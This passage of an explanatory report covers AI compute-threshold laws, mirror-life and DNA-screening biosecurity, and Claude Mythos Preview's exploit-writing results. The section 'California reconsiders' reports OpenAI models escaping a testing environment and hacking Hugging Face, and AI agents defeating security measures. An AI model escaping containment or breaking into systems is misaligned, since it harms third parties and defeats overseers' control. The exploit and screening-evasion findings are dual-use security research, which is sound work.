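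The following year Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the restriction on release. Companies must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat. Legislators had narrowed the bill in response to opposition, removing independent audits and raising the revenue threshold, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They conceded Newsom's earlier point in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

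New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated a final law closer to SB 53. Illinois has since passed the same type of law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach by arguing that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

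### The control on model weights

The January 2025 export control was the only measure in the table that restricted an activity once training compute reached a threshold. A company needed a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if training had taken 10^26 operations or more, unless the recipient was based in the United States or one of about 18 allied countries. The control did not apply to weights already published or to foreigners who used a model over the internet.

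The American threshold was reasonably suited to preventing a rival state from obtaining a finished American model, but it did less to prevent a rival from training its own. A few weeks earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released V3, an open-weight model that uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, one-thirtieth of the American threshold and roughly a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. Yet V3 outperformed the original GPT-4 on standard benchmarks.

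In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the wider rule containing the control. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* quotes the department's stated reason, which was that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements. The department did not argue that 10^26 was a poor measure of danger. Because the control never took practical effect, nobody can say how much trade it would have stopped or how many weights it would have kept from a rival. Thirteen months later, the same department restricted foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 with an order that named the model rather than using a threshold.

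### How a fixed line drifts

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If a capability initially takes *C* operations and methods become *g* times more efficient each year, then after *t* years the same capability takes *C* ÷ *g*^*t* operations.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two to six for *g*. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses about three. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into a single scale and estimates roughly six, which it describes as higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. The table applies these rates to a capability that initially takes 10^26 operations.

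| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |

At the highest rate, matching a model just above the American threshold would, a year later, take training compute not far above the European threshold. A few months after that, it would take less than either threshold. These rates describe average performance across many tests, so the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or more slowly.

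A threshold based on cost also drifts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold each year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, this cuts the cost of a given capability by a factor of about 3.9 a year, so matching a $100 million model would cost about $26 million a year later. SB 1047 applied only to models that exceeded both $100 million and 10^26 operations, so cheaper hardware alone could have exempted some models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

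Meanwhile, the compute that the largest developers use for their most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. Many of them would be well behind the best models by then. So a fixed threshold can increasingly catch models that have become ordinary and miss efficient ones that can do what only giant models could do when the law passed.

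Developers can also improve a model in ways that add little to its training total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes three:

- Letting a model work longer on each answer, for example by reasoning step by step or by producing many answers and choosing the best, takes no extra training.
- In *distillation*, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and gets comparable ability for much less compute.
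- *Fine-tuning*, further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training.

Limits on the compute a model uses in answering are hard to write into law. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a combined limit on compute used in training and in answering. Such a limit would depend partly on what each user does with the model, so an official could not apply it with a single check before release. However, there are technical limits to how much extra compute in answering can help. A model of GPT-4's level given 100,000 times the usual compute per answer might be unable to make good use of most of it.

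Distillation is easier to cover. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act included models distilled from a covered model if the process cost more than $5 million. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes more fixes of this kind and defends the thresholds because they let officials identify possibly dangerous systems in advance, though imperfectly.

### A first filter, or a false measure of risk

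Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the best-known defence of these thresholds, argues that they should serve as an initial filter. Compute correlates with capability, and anyone with the training plan can calculate it before there is a model to test. A model that exceeds the threshold gets closer scrutiny, including capability tests, and the test results should determine whether it needs restrictions.

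On this view, testing too many models does little harm, because a developer whose model passes loses only some time and money. Missing a dangerous model is the serious problem, because nobody tests models that fall below the threshold. The threshold should therefore be set low and lowered further as methods improve, which conflicts with the wish to spare small companies.

In 2024 Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then headed the research lab of the AI company Cohere, wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). If the correlation is weak enough, a compute threshold mostly directs attention to the wrong models. Heim and Koessler accept part of this criticism, since they discuss when and how governments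 should update the threshold and what else they could measure.

Both sides were arguing mostly about the future, but by 2025 there were already signs that training compute was becoming a less reliable guide to capability. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, yet GPT-5 did better on a range of benchmarks.

Stronger evidence came on December 4, 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, another Anthropic researcher confirmed that the totals include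 reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

California's SB 53 counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so Anthropic's totals are close to what the law measures. If a model falls below 10^26 operations on that count, the law does not treat it as a frontier model, and the developer does not have to publish a report on it. A large company that has trained even one model above the threshold must still publish its general safety framework.

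The statement covers only "most" models, so the strongest may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong thread, noted that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable could have used more than 10^26 without contradicting it, and guessed that they did. Anthropic has not published figures that would settle this. If he is right, the American threshold still covers the models that have worried governments most, but misses weaker, still highly capable ones such as some versions of Claude Opus. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and presumably covers more of the models, though backslashN quotes Anthropic as saying that many used "considerably less" than 10^26.

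Kaplan also reported that outsiders had typically overestimated the compute behind Claude models. Heim and Koessler's claim that compute is easy to measure therefore holds for the developer and for an inspector with access to its records, but much less for anyone checking from outside. A regulator who relies on public estimates will sometimes be wrong about which models a law covers.

The evidence favours Hooker on fixed thresholds, because the one that legislators carried over from 2023 no longer separates frontier models from the rest, roughly as the sixfold estimate predicts. It is less damaging to Heim and Koessler, who wanted a filter that governments would update and follow with tests. The American laws mostly have the filter without the updates or tests. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year from 2027. A July 2025 draft of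 SB 53 would have let the attorney general revise which developers the law covered, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law only requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the legislature each year, starting by January 1, 2027.

The consequences may be larger for international agreements. Several proposals for slowing AI development rely on inspectors watching every data centre big enough to train a dangerous model. In backslashN's view, Anthropic's figures are "really bad news" for these plans because smaller, unmonitored centres may soon be able to train such a model, if they can't already. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26, which requires a large data centre. Nesov's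 inputs are guesses, but the reasoning shows why a compute threshold can be too high to cover today's ordinary frontier models and still be useful against a secret attempt to build the strongest.

### What could replace the number

One option is to add criteria about the company, as SB 53 already does with revenue. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists 10^26 operations alongside a company's valuation, capital raised, research spending, revenue and staff, and adds a separate requirement about what its systems can do. A commission could adjust the compute figure. Company criteria exempt small firms and are harder to escape through better algorithms. But they measure a company's size, so they would miss a small team with an efficient and dangerous model.

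In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on *pretraining loss* and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss means a better model. It has an advantage over compute because it reflects improvements in prediction that come from more efficient training methods.

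Loss does not reflect what happens in later training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. Companies also measure loss on different collections of text, which makes a shared limit hard to define. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

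Anthropic would instead combine three assessments: what the finished model can do, whether it can escape monitoring, and how much of the work on new models AI is doing. Outside evaluators would have access to the company's internal processes. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines similar legislation, with mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and speed limits to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop their own successors without people. Kaplan and Amodei both work for Anthropic, which these rules would govern, and replacing a numerical threshold with expert judgement gives the company more room to argue. That is a reason to insist on the independent evaluators that both propose.

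Tests of a model's abilities measure dangerous capability more directly than training compute does, but they are slow and can lag behind the models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. If a model completes nearly every task in a test, the result sets only a lower bound on what it can do. Compute measurements have no such upper limit, which is one reason to keep using them to trigger further testing. The US government's later vetting of new models relies on capability tests.

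*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's compute that goes to research on new capabilities. Companies would disclose how they divide their compute between serving customers, safety work and capabilities research, and an independent auditor would check. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration driven by AI improving itself, by a year. The cap does not depend on identifying dangerous models, which compute thresholds do badly. It also fits Kaplan's view that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Its weak point is that a company could label a capabilities project as safety research.

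### California reconsiders

In 2026, OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law, SB 53, did not apply to the incident, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, calls this gap a mistake. A likely reason for the gap is the law's definition of a reportable incident. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, so a break-in without such harm can go unreported however large the model, and a lower compute threshold would not change that.

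In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Newsom ordered a review in September. The recitals of *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cite apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that defeated security measures. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (LAist, 2026) says the order revives parts of the bill that Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

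The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and release. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement. The baseline standards would apply regardless of the 10^26 compute threshold, but they could burden thousands of firms whose products pose no catastrophic risk, unless the standards are light or rise with tested capability. SB 53 left out restrictions like the shutdown power, and how blunt that power is would depend on what evidence the state needs before using it.

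*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, still treats the choice of which companies to cover as an open design question. It presents the law chiefly as a way to produce evidence for later rules, and the law would produce less of that evidence if developers didn't have to report on capable models below the compute threshold. The legislature may take this up soon. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature from January 2027 on the recommendations.

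## Mirror life and AI-designed toxins, two warnings that proposed their own remedy

California's legislators settled on a threshold of 10^26 operations partly because they had no agreed test of dangerous capability to write into law. In two recent cases from biology, the people who gave the warning also proposed what should be restricted. In December 2024, 38 scientists asked the world not to build mirror bacteria, and listed which research should stop and which should continue. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers described a gap in the software that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders. By then, the team and the suppliers had developed and installed a fix.

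### Why a mirror bacterium might be dangerous

Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, a property called *chirality*. Life on Earth builds its DNA and RNA from right-handed parts and its proteins almost entirely from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one, because evolution works in small steps and all of a cell's chiral molecules would have to be reversed at once.

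With suitable food, a mirror bacterium would work just like its ordinary counterpart. The danger would come from its contact with other living things, whose defences depend on molecules that fit together by shape. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explain how those defences might fail.

The receptors an animal's immune system uses to detect invaders are chiral, so they may not attach properly to mirror molecules. After detection, immune cells cut the invader's proteins into pieces and display them, which helps start antibody production. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably lead to antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut or lungs, and a healthy immune system usually clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed the host.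 They might also infect an unusually wide range of animals and plants, because they would not need special adaptations to each one.

Outside a host, mirror bacteria would be immune to the viruses that normally infect bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would struggle to use many common nutrients, which also have a handedness. But some bacteria, including *E. coli*, can live on nutrients that have none, and many natural environments contain enough of these nutrients for common bacteria to grow.

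### How the authors reached their warning

Chemists raised the basic worry in 1992, when they pointed out that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life, but few people followed it up. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. John Glass, one of the synthetic biologists there, later recalled that no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist attended. That year the foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to build mirror cells.

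Ornes recounts in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that the charity Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt's work on biosecurity, including mirror life, in 2019. Esvelt was also the senior scientist behind the MIT classroom exercise with chatbots. In February 2022 he described his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping he had missed something. Relman hoped so too, and consulted ecologists and immunologists. The group that formed around them treated the danger as a hypothesis and asked experts to disprove it. One of them, the immunologist Timothy Hand, was unworried at first because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he looked at the steps that come before antibody production.

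The classroom exercise lasted an hour and had no comparison group. The mirror-life analysis took almost three years, and its 38 authors included people who had wanted to build mirror bacteria themselves. Kate Adamala, the lead author, had shared the 2019 grant. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also helps pay for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the nonprofit that continues the work, so a sceptic could again ask whether the funder wanted a particular answer. But the authors explained their reasoning in a 299-page technical report, and several of them had a professional interest in finding that the risk was small.

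They also briefed officials before publishing. Relman spoke to the White House and the National Security Agency, and colleagues met the main US science funders, the United Nations and the British and Singaporean governments.

### What they wanted to stop and what they wanted to leave alone

Adamala and colleagues made separate recommendations for mirror organisms, their most important components and the much larger field of mirror chemistry.

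| Activity | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Research with the goal of creating mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards | Do not permit or fund it |
| Making a complete mirror genome, or enough mirror proteins to build a cell | Prevent it |
| Buying the building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA, or short strands of them | Consider monitoring purchases |
| Making mirror molecules for medicine or research | No new restrictions |
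| Building synthetic cells of normal chirality | Continue most of this work |
| Studying immune responses, detection and countermeasures | Consider international programmes that never make mirror bacteria or their key precursors |

They called their analysis "necessarily uncertain", wrote that they could not rule out the worst outcome, and invited contrary evidence. Their proposed ban would apply unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They estimated that the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away. Creating it within ten years would take money and effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, which took 13 years and cost about $3.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

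Building a mirror bacterium and seeing what it does would best settle the question, but the scientists who warned about mirror life want to prevent that experiment. They argued that nobody could rely on containment, because laboratories have accidents and bacteria can evolve past built-in safeguards. Even if one team made a safe version, others could use the same methods to make an unsafe one.

Somebody who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand could still reasonably support a ban on mirror bacteria, because it would sacrifice little. The bacteria could serve as factories for mirror molecules, but chemists can make these in other ways. The argument is much weaker for banning work on mirror molecules themselves, which could have large medical benefits. For example, a drug made from them may last longer in the body because enzymes cannot easily break it down.

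### The response up to late 2026

Funders could act quickly because they could refuse grants without anyone's permission. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other American funders announced that they would not fund research aimed at creating mirror organisms. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that UKRI, Britain's public research funder, responded more mildly by adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells.

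Official summaries mostly kept the distinction between molecules and organisms. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) states that mirror molecules "are not a focus of concern", although they may carry some risk. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, also treats the molecules as low-risk and calls for a global forum to agree on red lines. But the board describes the risks of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high", which is more definite than Adamala and colleagues had been.

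The US government included mirror organisms in its July 2026 policy on high-risk research. The policy's broad definition of dangerous experiments alarmed many microbiologists, but its footnote on mirror organisms is close to what the 38 authors had asked funders to do. Like the rest of the policy, the footnote does not apply to privately funded work.

No binding international ban on mirror life exists. Options under discussion include a prohibition through the Biological Weapons Convention and legal limits on the mirror DNA that companies may sell. Those limits might allow short stretches with a few genes but not anything resembling a whole genome. The policy institute RAND has proposed a plan for the United States in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many scientists and officials at first thought self-regulation might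 be enough, but often changed their minds after working through scenarios in which things went wrong.

Self-regulation seems to have worked so far. Ireland reports that the co-authors know of nobody still trying to build a mirror bacterium, which is about as much as a voluntary effort could achieve, though they would not know about a secret project. There has also been some progress on preparing in case self-regulation fails. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported in November that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life.

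### Scientists who would draw the line elsewhere

Some scientists doubt the danger itself. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026) that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also argued that several common antibiotics should work because they do not depend on chirality, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He expects drug-resistant pathogens to be a greater threat. Other critics point out that the immune system already deals with sugar chains called glycans, which occur in both mirror-image forms.

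These objections weaken the claim that mirror bacteria would be invisible to the immune system, but they do not show that an animal would clear an infection. Responding to an injected fragment is different from stopping a multiplying microbe. Computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggest that few existing antibiotics would work, and WHO also expects only a few to work. Even a good drug would help wild plants and animals less than it would help patients.

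The centre is offering grants for laboratory tests of both questions that do not involve making mirror bacteria. The results could justify loosening or tightening the proposed restrictions. The 2024 paper called for this kind of evidence.

Other critics think the warning came too early. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, considers mirror organisms far beyond present-day science. He opposes a broad moratorium on early research that could have medical benefits. At a 2025 workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), planning committee member Romy Chakraborty called it premature to identify ways to reduce the risk. The workshop did not seek a consensus, so this was a personal view and not the academies' advice.

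Most of the practical disagreement is about the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes assemble proteins in cells, and a mirror version would make mirror proteins much more efficiently than chemical synthesis. That would help drug developers and also anyone trying to build a mirror cell. Adamala would draw the line at the mirror ribosome, because she thinks the steps from there to a mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu sees a large gap between a ribosome and a living organism. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience would prefer that nobody made a mirror ribosome, but could accept one that researchers never put into a cell.

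A ribosome contains more than 50 proteins, far fewer than a whole bacterium, so the 2024 recommendations did not clearly cover it. Zhu has some reason to fear that the restrictions will spread from organisms to useful chemistry. Sebastian Oehm, another of the 38 authors, replies that a limit set just before the final step is dangerous because even slightly exceeding it could be disastrous. Both concerns are reasonable, and which matters more depends on how hard it is to get from a ribosome to a cell. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas, who ranks mirror life about 382nd among threats to humanity, nevertheless told the workshop that the ribosome might be a red line.

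Fady wants to begin with a moratorium on research that aims directly at mirror life and leave the ribosome to later negotiations. Almost nobody opposes such a moratorium, and starting with it would protect that part of the proposal. It would also give Zhu's laboratory time to show what mirror ribosomes are good for, though Oehm warns that the research may exceed some of the possible limits before anyone has discussed them.

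### The Microsoft study of DNA screening

The proposal to limit sales of mirror DNA would rely on companies that already check orders for ordinary DNA. Laboratories commonly send a sequence to a supplier, which makes and ships the molecule. Many suppliers compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check that the customer is legitimate. In 2009 they formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to develop these voluntary safeguards.

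In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found that AI can design altered versions of toxins and other dangerous proteins that screening software does not always recognise. According to heise online's *Study*, they tested four commercial screening systems on more than 75,000 such designs, and the systems missed thousands of them.

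The team told the suppliers in confidence before publishing, a practice borrowed from cybersecurity called coordinated disclosure. Eric Horvitz, a co-author and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, writes in his summary of the work, *The Paraphrase Project*, that the team worked with four DNA synthesis companies to test the software and develop updates. In a second trial, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the engineering news site GlobalSpec.

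The other 3% still got through. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unclear how many of those the software missed, or of those it caught, would have been harmful. The figure also applies only to suppliers that screen and have installed the update. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, an outside expert raised the harder problem of predicting the danger of newly created proteins when current software screens for known ones.

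Wittmann and colleagues published the detection rates but not all of the data behind them. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code in tiers by hazard. Researchers requesting access must give their identity, institution and purpose, and experts review each request. The chair of the US biosecurity board had wanted something similar for the details of the ferret studies. Tiered access also addresses the complaint that outsiders could not check the results behind Anthropic's 2023 warning.

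The study could easily have prompted calls to restrict protein-design software, which researchers use to develop medicines and materials. The team instead focused on the point where a design becomes a physical molecule. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a companion paper, calls this step "a key choke point". A check there doesn't restrict the design tools, and it applies whichever AI model the customer used. According to a summary by the DNA supplier IDT, the team recommended continued testing of the software and government funding for research on better methods.

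### Screening policy in 2025 and 2026

Government policy on DNA screening was already unsettled when the study appeared. In 2024 the White House science office had issued a framework requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened orders. The requirement was due to take effect in late April 2025. On May 5, the executive order that suspended funding for gain-of-function research also told the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, with stronger and more enforceable screening. In July, the administration's AI Action Plan again called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen, with enforcement instead of voluntary promises. The 90-day deadline passed without a new framework, so a broad order about one danger had left the status of a narrower safeguard uncertain.

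On June 3, 2026, a coalition of scientists, executives and former officials asked Congress in an open letter to make screening mandatory for everyone. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, executives of DNA suppliers, and at least five of the 38 mirror-life authors. Sayash Kapoor, whose team had found in 2024 that most studies of the misuse of open AI models were incomplete, also signed.

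The signatories asked suppliers and companies that make DNA synthesis machines to check orders for dangerous sequences, verify customers, and keep records so that investigators can trace a threat that gets past the first check. Those records would help investigators trace orders in the 3% that the updated software missed.

The letter could attract both AI executives and sceptics because it does not depend on a forecast about AI. Someone who thinks chatbots add nothing to the risk can still want suppliers to check orders for smallpox. The signatories called the evidence on present threats "genuinely mixed", which fits the results of the novice trial Hong and colleagues had published in February. They saw only a "real possibility" that AI would erode the knowledge barriers to biological weapons, and noted that scientists had supported screening for decades.

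Some signatories also stood to gain from a screening law. DNA suppliers that already pay for screening would benefit because their competitors would have to pay for it too, and AI developers would take on no new duty. The signatories called screening one of the least disruptive biosecurity measures but did not estimate its cost to small suppliers or laboratories. A national law would also not bind suppliers abroad.

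Later accounts of the letter left out its caveats. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), which begins *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, includes the claim that AI "is making it too easy to design and create bioweapons". Three weeks after the letter appeared, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) quoted its "real possibility" sentence to the White House science office but omitted the words about mixed evidence just before it. The senator added that AI "is now capable of developing synthetic nucleic acid". AI can design a sequence, but a supplier or a machine still has to make the molecule, which is why screening could work.

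Such errors do less damage when a warning includes a specific request. An official who believes the headline and follows the letter's advice would still require suppliers to check their orders. Amodei's 2023 testimony was easier to misread once its condition about safeguards was omitted.

### Which conditions a researcher can influence

The two warnings arose in different circumstances.

| | Mirror life | AI-designed toxins |
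|---|---|---|
| Timing | At least a decade before anyone could do it | After the design tools were in use |
| Who had to act first | Funders and a small research field | A few makers and users of screening software |
| Existing industry | None for mirror bacteria, but a growing interest in mirror molecules | Established DNA suppliers, many already screening |
| Available fix | Not building the organism | A software update, plus customer checks and records |

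When only a few laboratories or companies have to cooperate, researchers can approach all of them before publishing, as the Microsoft team did with suppliers. The mirror-life group went further and recruited some of the scientists most likely to build a mirror cell, who then publicly gave up that goal.

Researchers also cannot control whether an industry already depends on the dangerous activity. Agreement on mirror life was easy where nobody had much to lose, but it broke down over the mirror ribosome, where some laboratories do have much to lose. As Oehm points out, mirror molecules are useful and fairly safe, while mirror bacteria are dangerous and not very useful. Few technologies have useful and dangerous parts that are so easy to separate, and careful wording cannot make them separable.

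Researchers have more control over timing. Anyone could have pursued the 1992 warning before funders put money into mirror cells, but no one did so seriously until 2019. The Microsoft team had no control over when protein-design tools arrived, but it could delay its announcement until the suppliers had a fix. It could also help write the fix, which is possible for a software flaw but rarely for a pathogen.

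A precise request can still be followed by a broad rule. The US biosecurity board's advice on the ferret studies concerned only two papers, but the 2014 pause stopped new funding for a whole class of experiments.

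## Claude Mythos Preview and government vetting of new models

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of apparently serious flaws in widely used software. The Microsoft team had waited to publish until DNA suppliers had a fix, but when Anthropic made its announcement, the software's maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws. Anthropic described what the model could do, kept most of the flaws secret, and gave access only to organisations that could use the model for defence. Two months later, President Trump signed an order setting up government tests of such models before release.

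### What Anthropic measured

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple set-up. Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system with no internet connection and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph telling it to find a security flaw. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, and a final copy checked whether each reported bug was real and important.

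Claude Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The thousand runs on OpenBSD that found this bug cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

Earlier models could also find flaws, but they rarely managed to write exploits for them. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview's ability to do so the most worrying change. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) added results from two new academic benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

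| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits for known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Full control of a program, from about 7,000 starting points in open-source projects | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits for 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym: exploits for 898 known flaws, two hours each | 15 | 157 |

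In three of these tests, the researchers told the model about a flaw that developers had already fixed, so the scores measure skill at writing exploits, not finding flaws. ExploitGym's main results come from runs with some standard defences switched off, and even then Mythos Preview failed on more than four-fifths of the tasks. It could not produce a working exploit for one of the new flaws it found, which was in software that keeps customers of a cloud service apart.

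The comparison with an older model shows rapid progress, but it does not measure uplift, because there was no control group of people working without Mythos Preview. The evidence on novices is anecdotal. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning, but they don't say how often such attempts failed.

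Outsiders also could not check most of the new flaws, because publishing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic published *hashes* of some of them, digital fingerprints that will let it prove later what it knew in April. It also hired security professionals to review a sample of 198 reports, and the reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. The figure of thousands of serious flaws depends on the rest of the reports being about as accurate. Even so, Anthropic published far more evidence than it had for its 2023 warning about biological weapons.

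### What the British testers found

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested the model independently. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level exercises. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which would be about 20 hours of work for a human expert. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

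With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The institute had also given the model access to the network, which had no active defenders, and did not penalize it for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

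In May the institute tested a newer version. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it completed the same network in six of ten attempts and a second network in three of ten. The rise from three to six on the first network could be chance, but the second had not been solved before.

Other companies' models were improving as well. In February the institute had estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

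### Why access went to defenders first

Carlini and colleagues expected such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compared the models to *fuzzers*, programs that find bugs by feeding software huge amounts of random input. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security experts had once feared, but they are now a standard defensive tool. The danger was that, during the transition, attackers might get a powerful model before anyone had repaired the flaws it could find.

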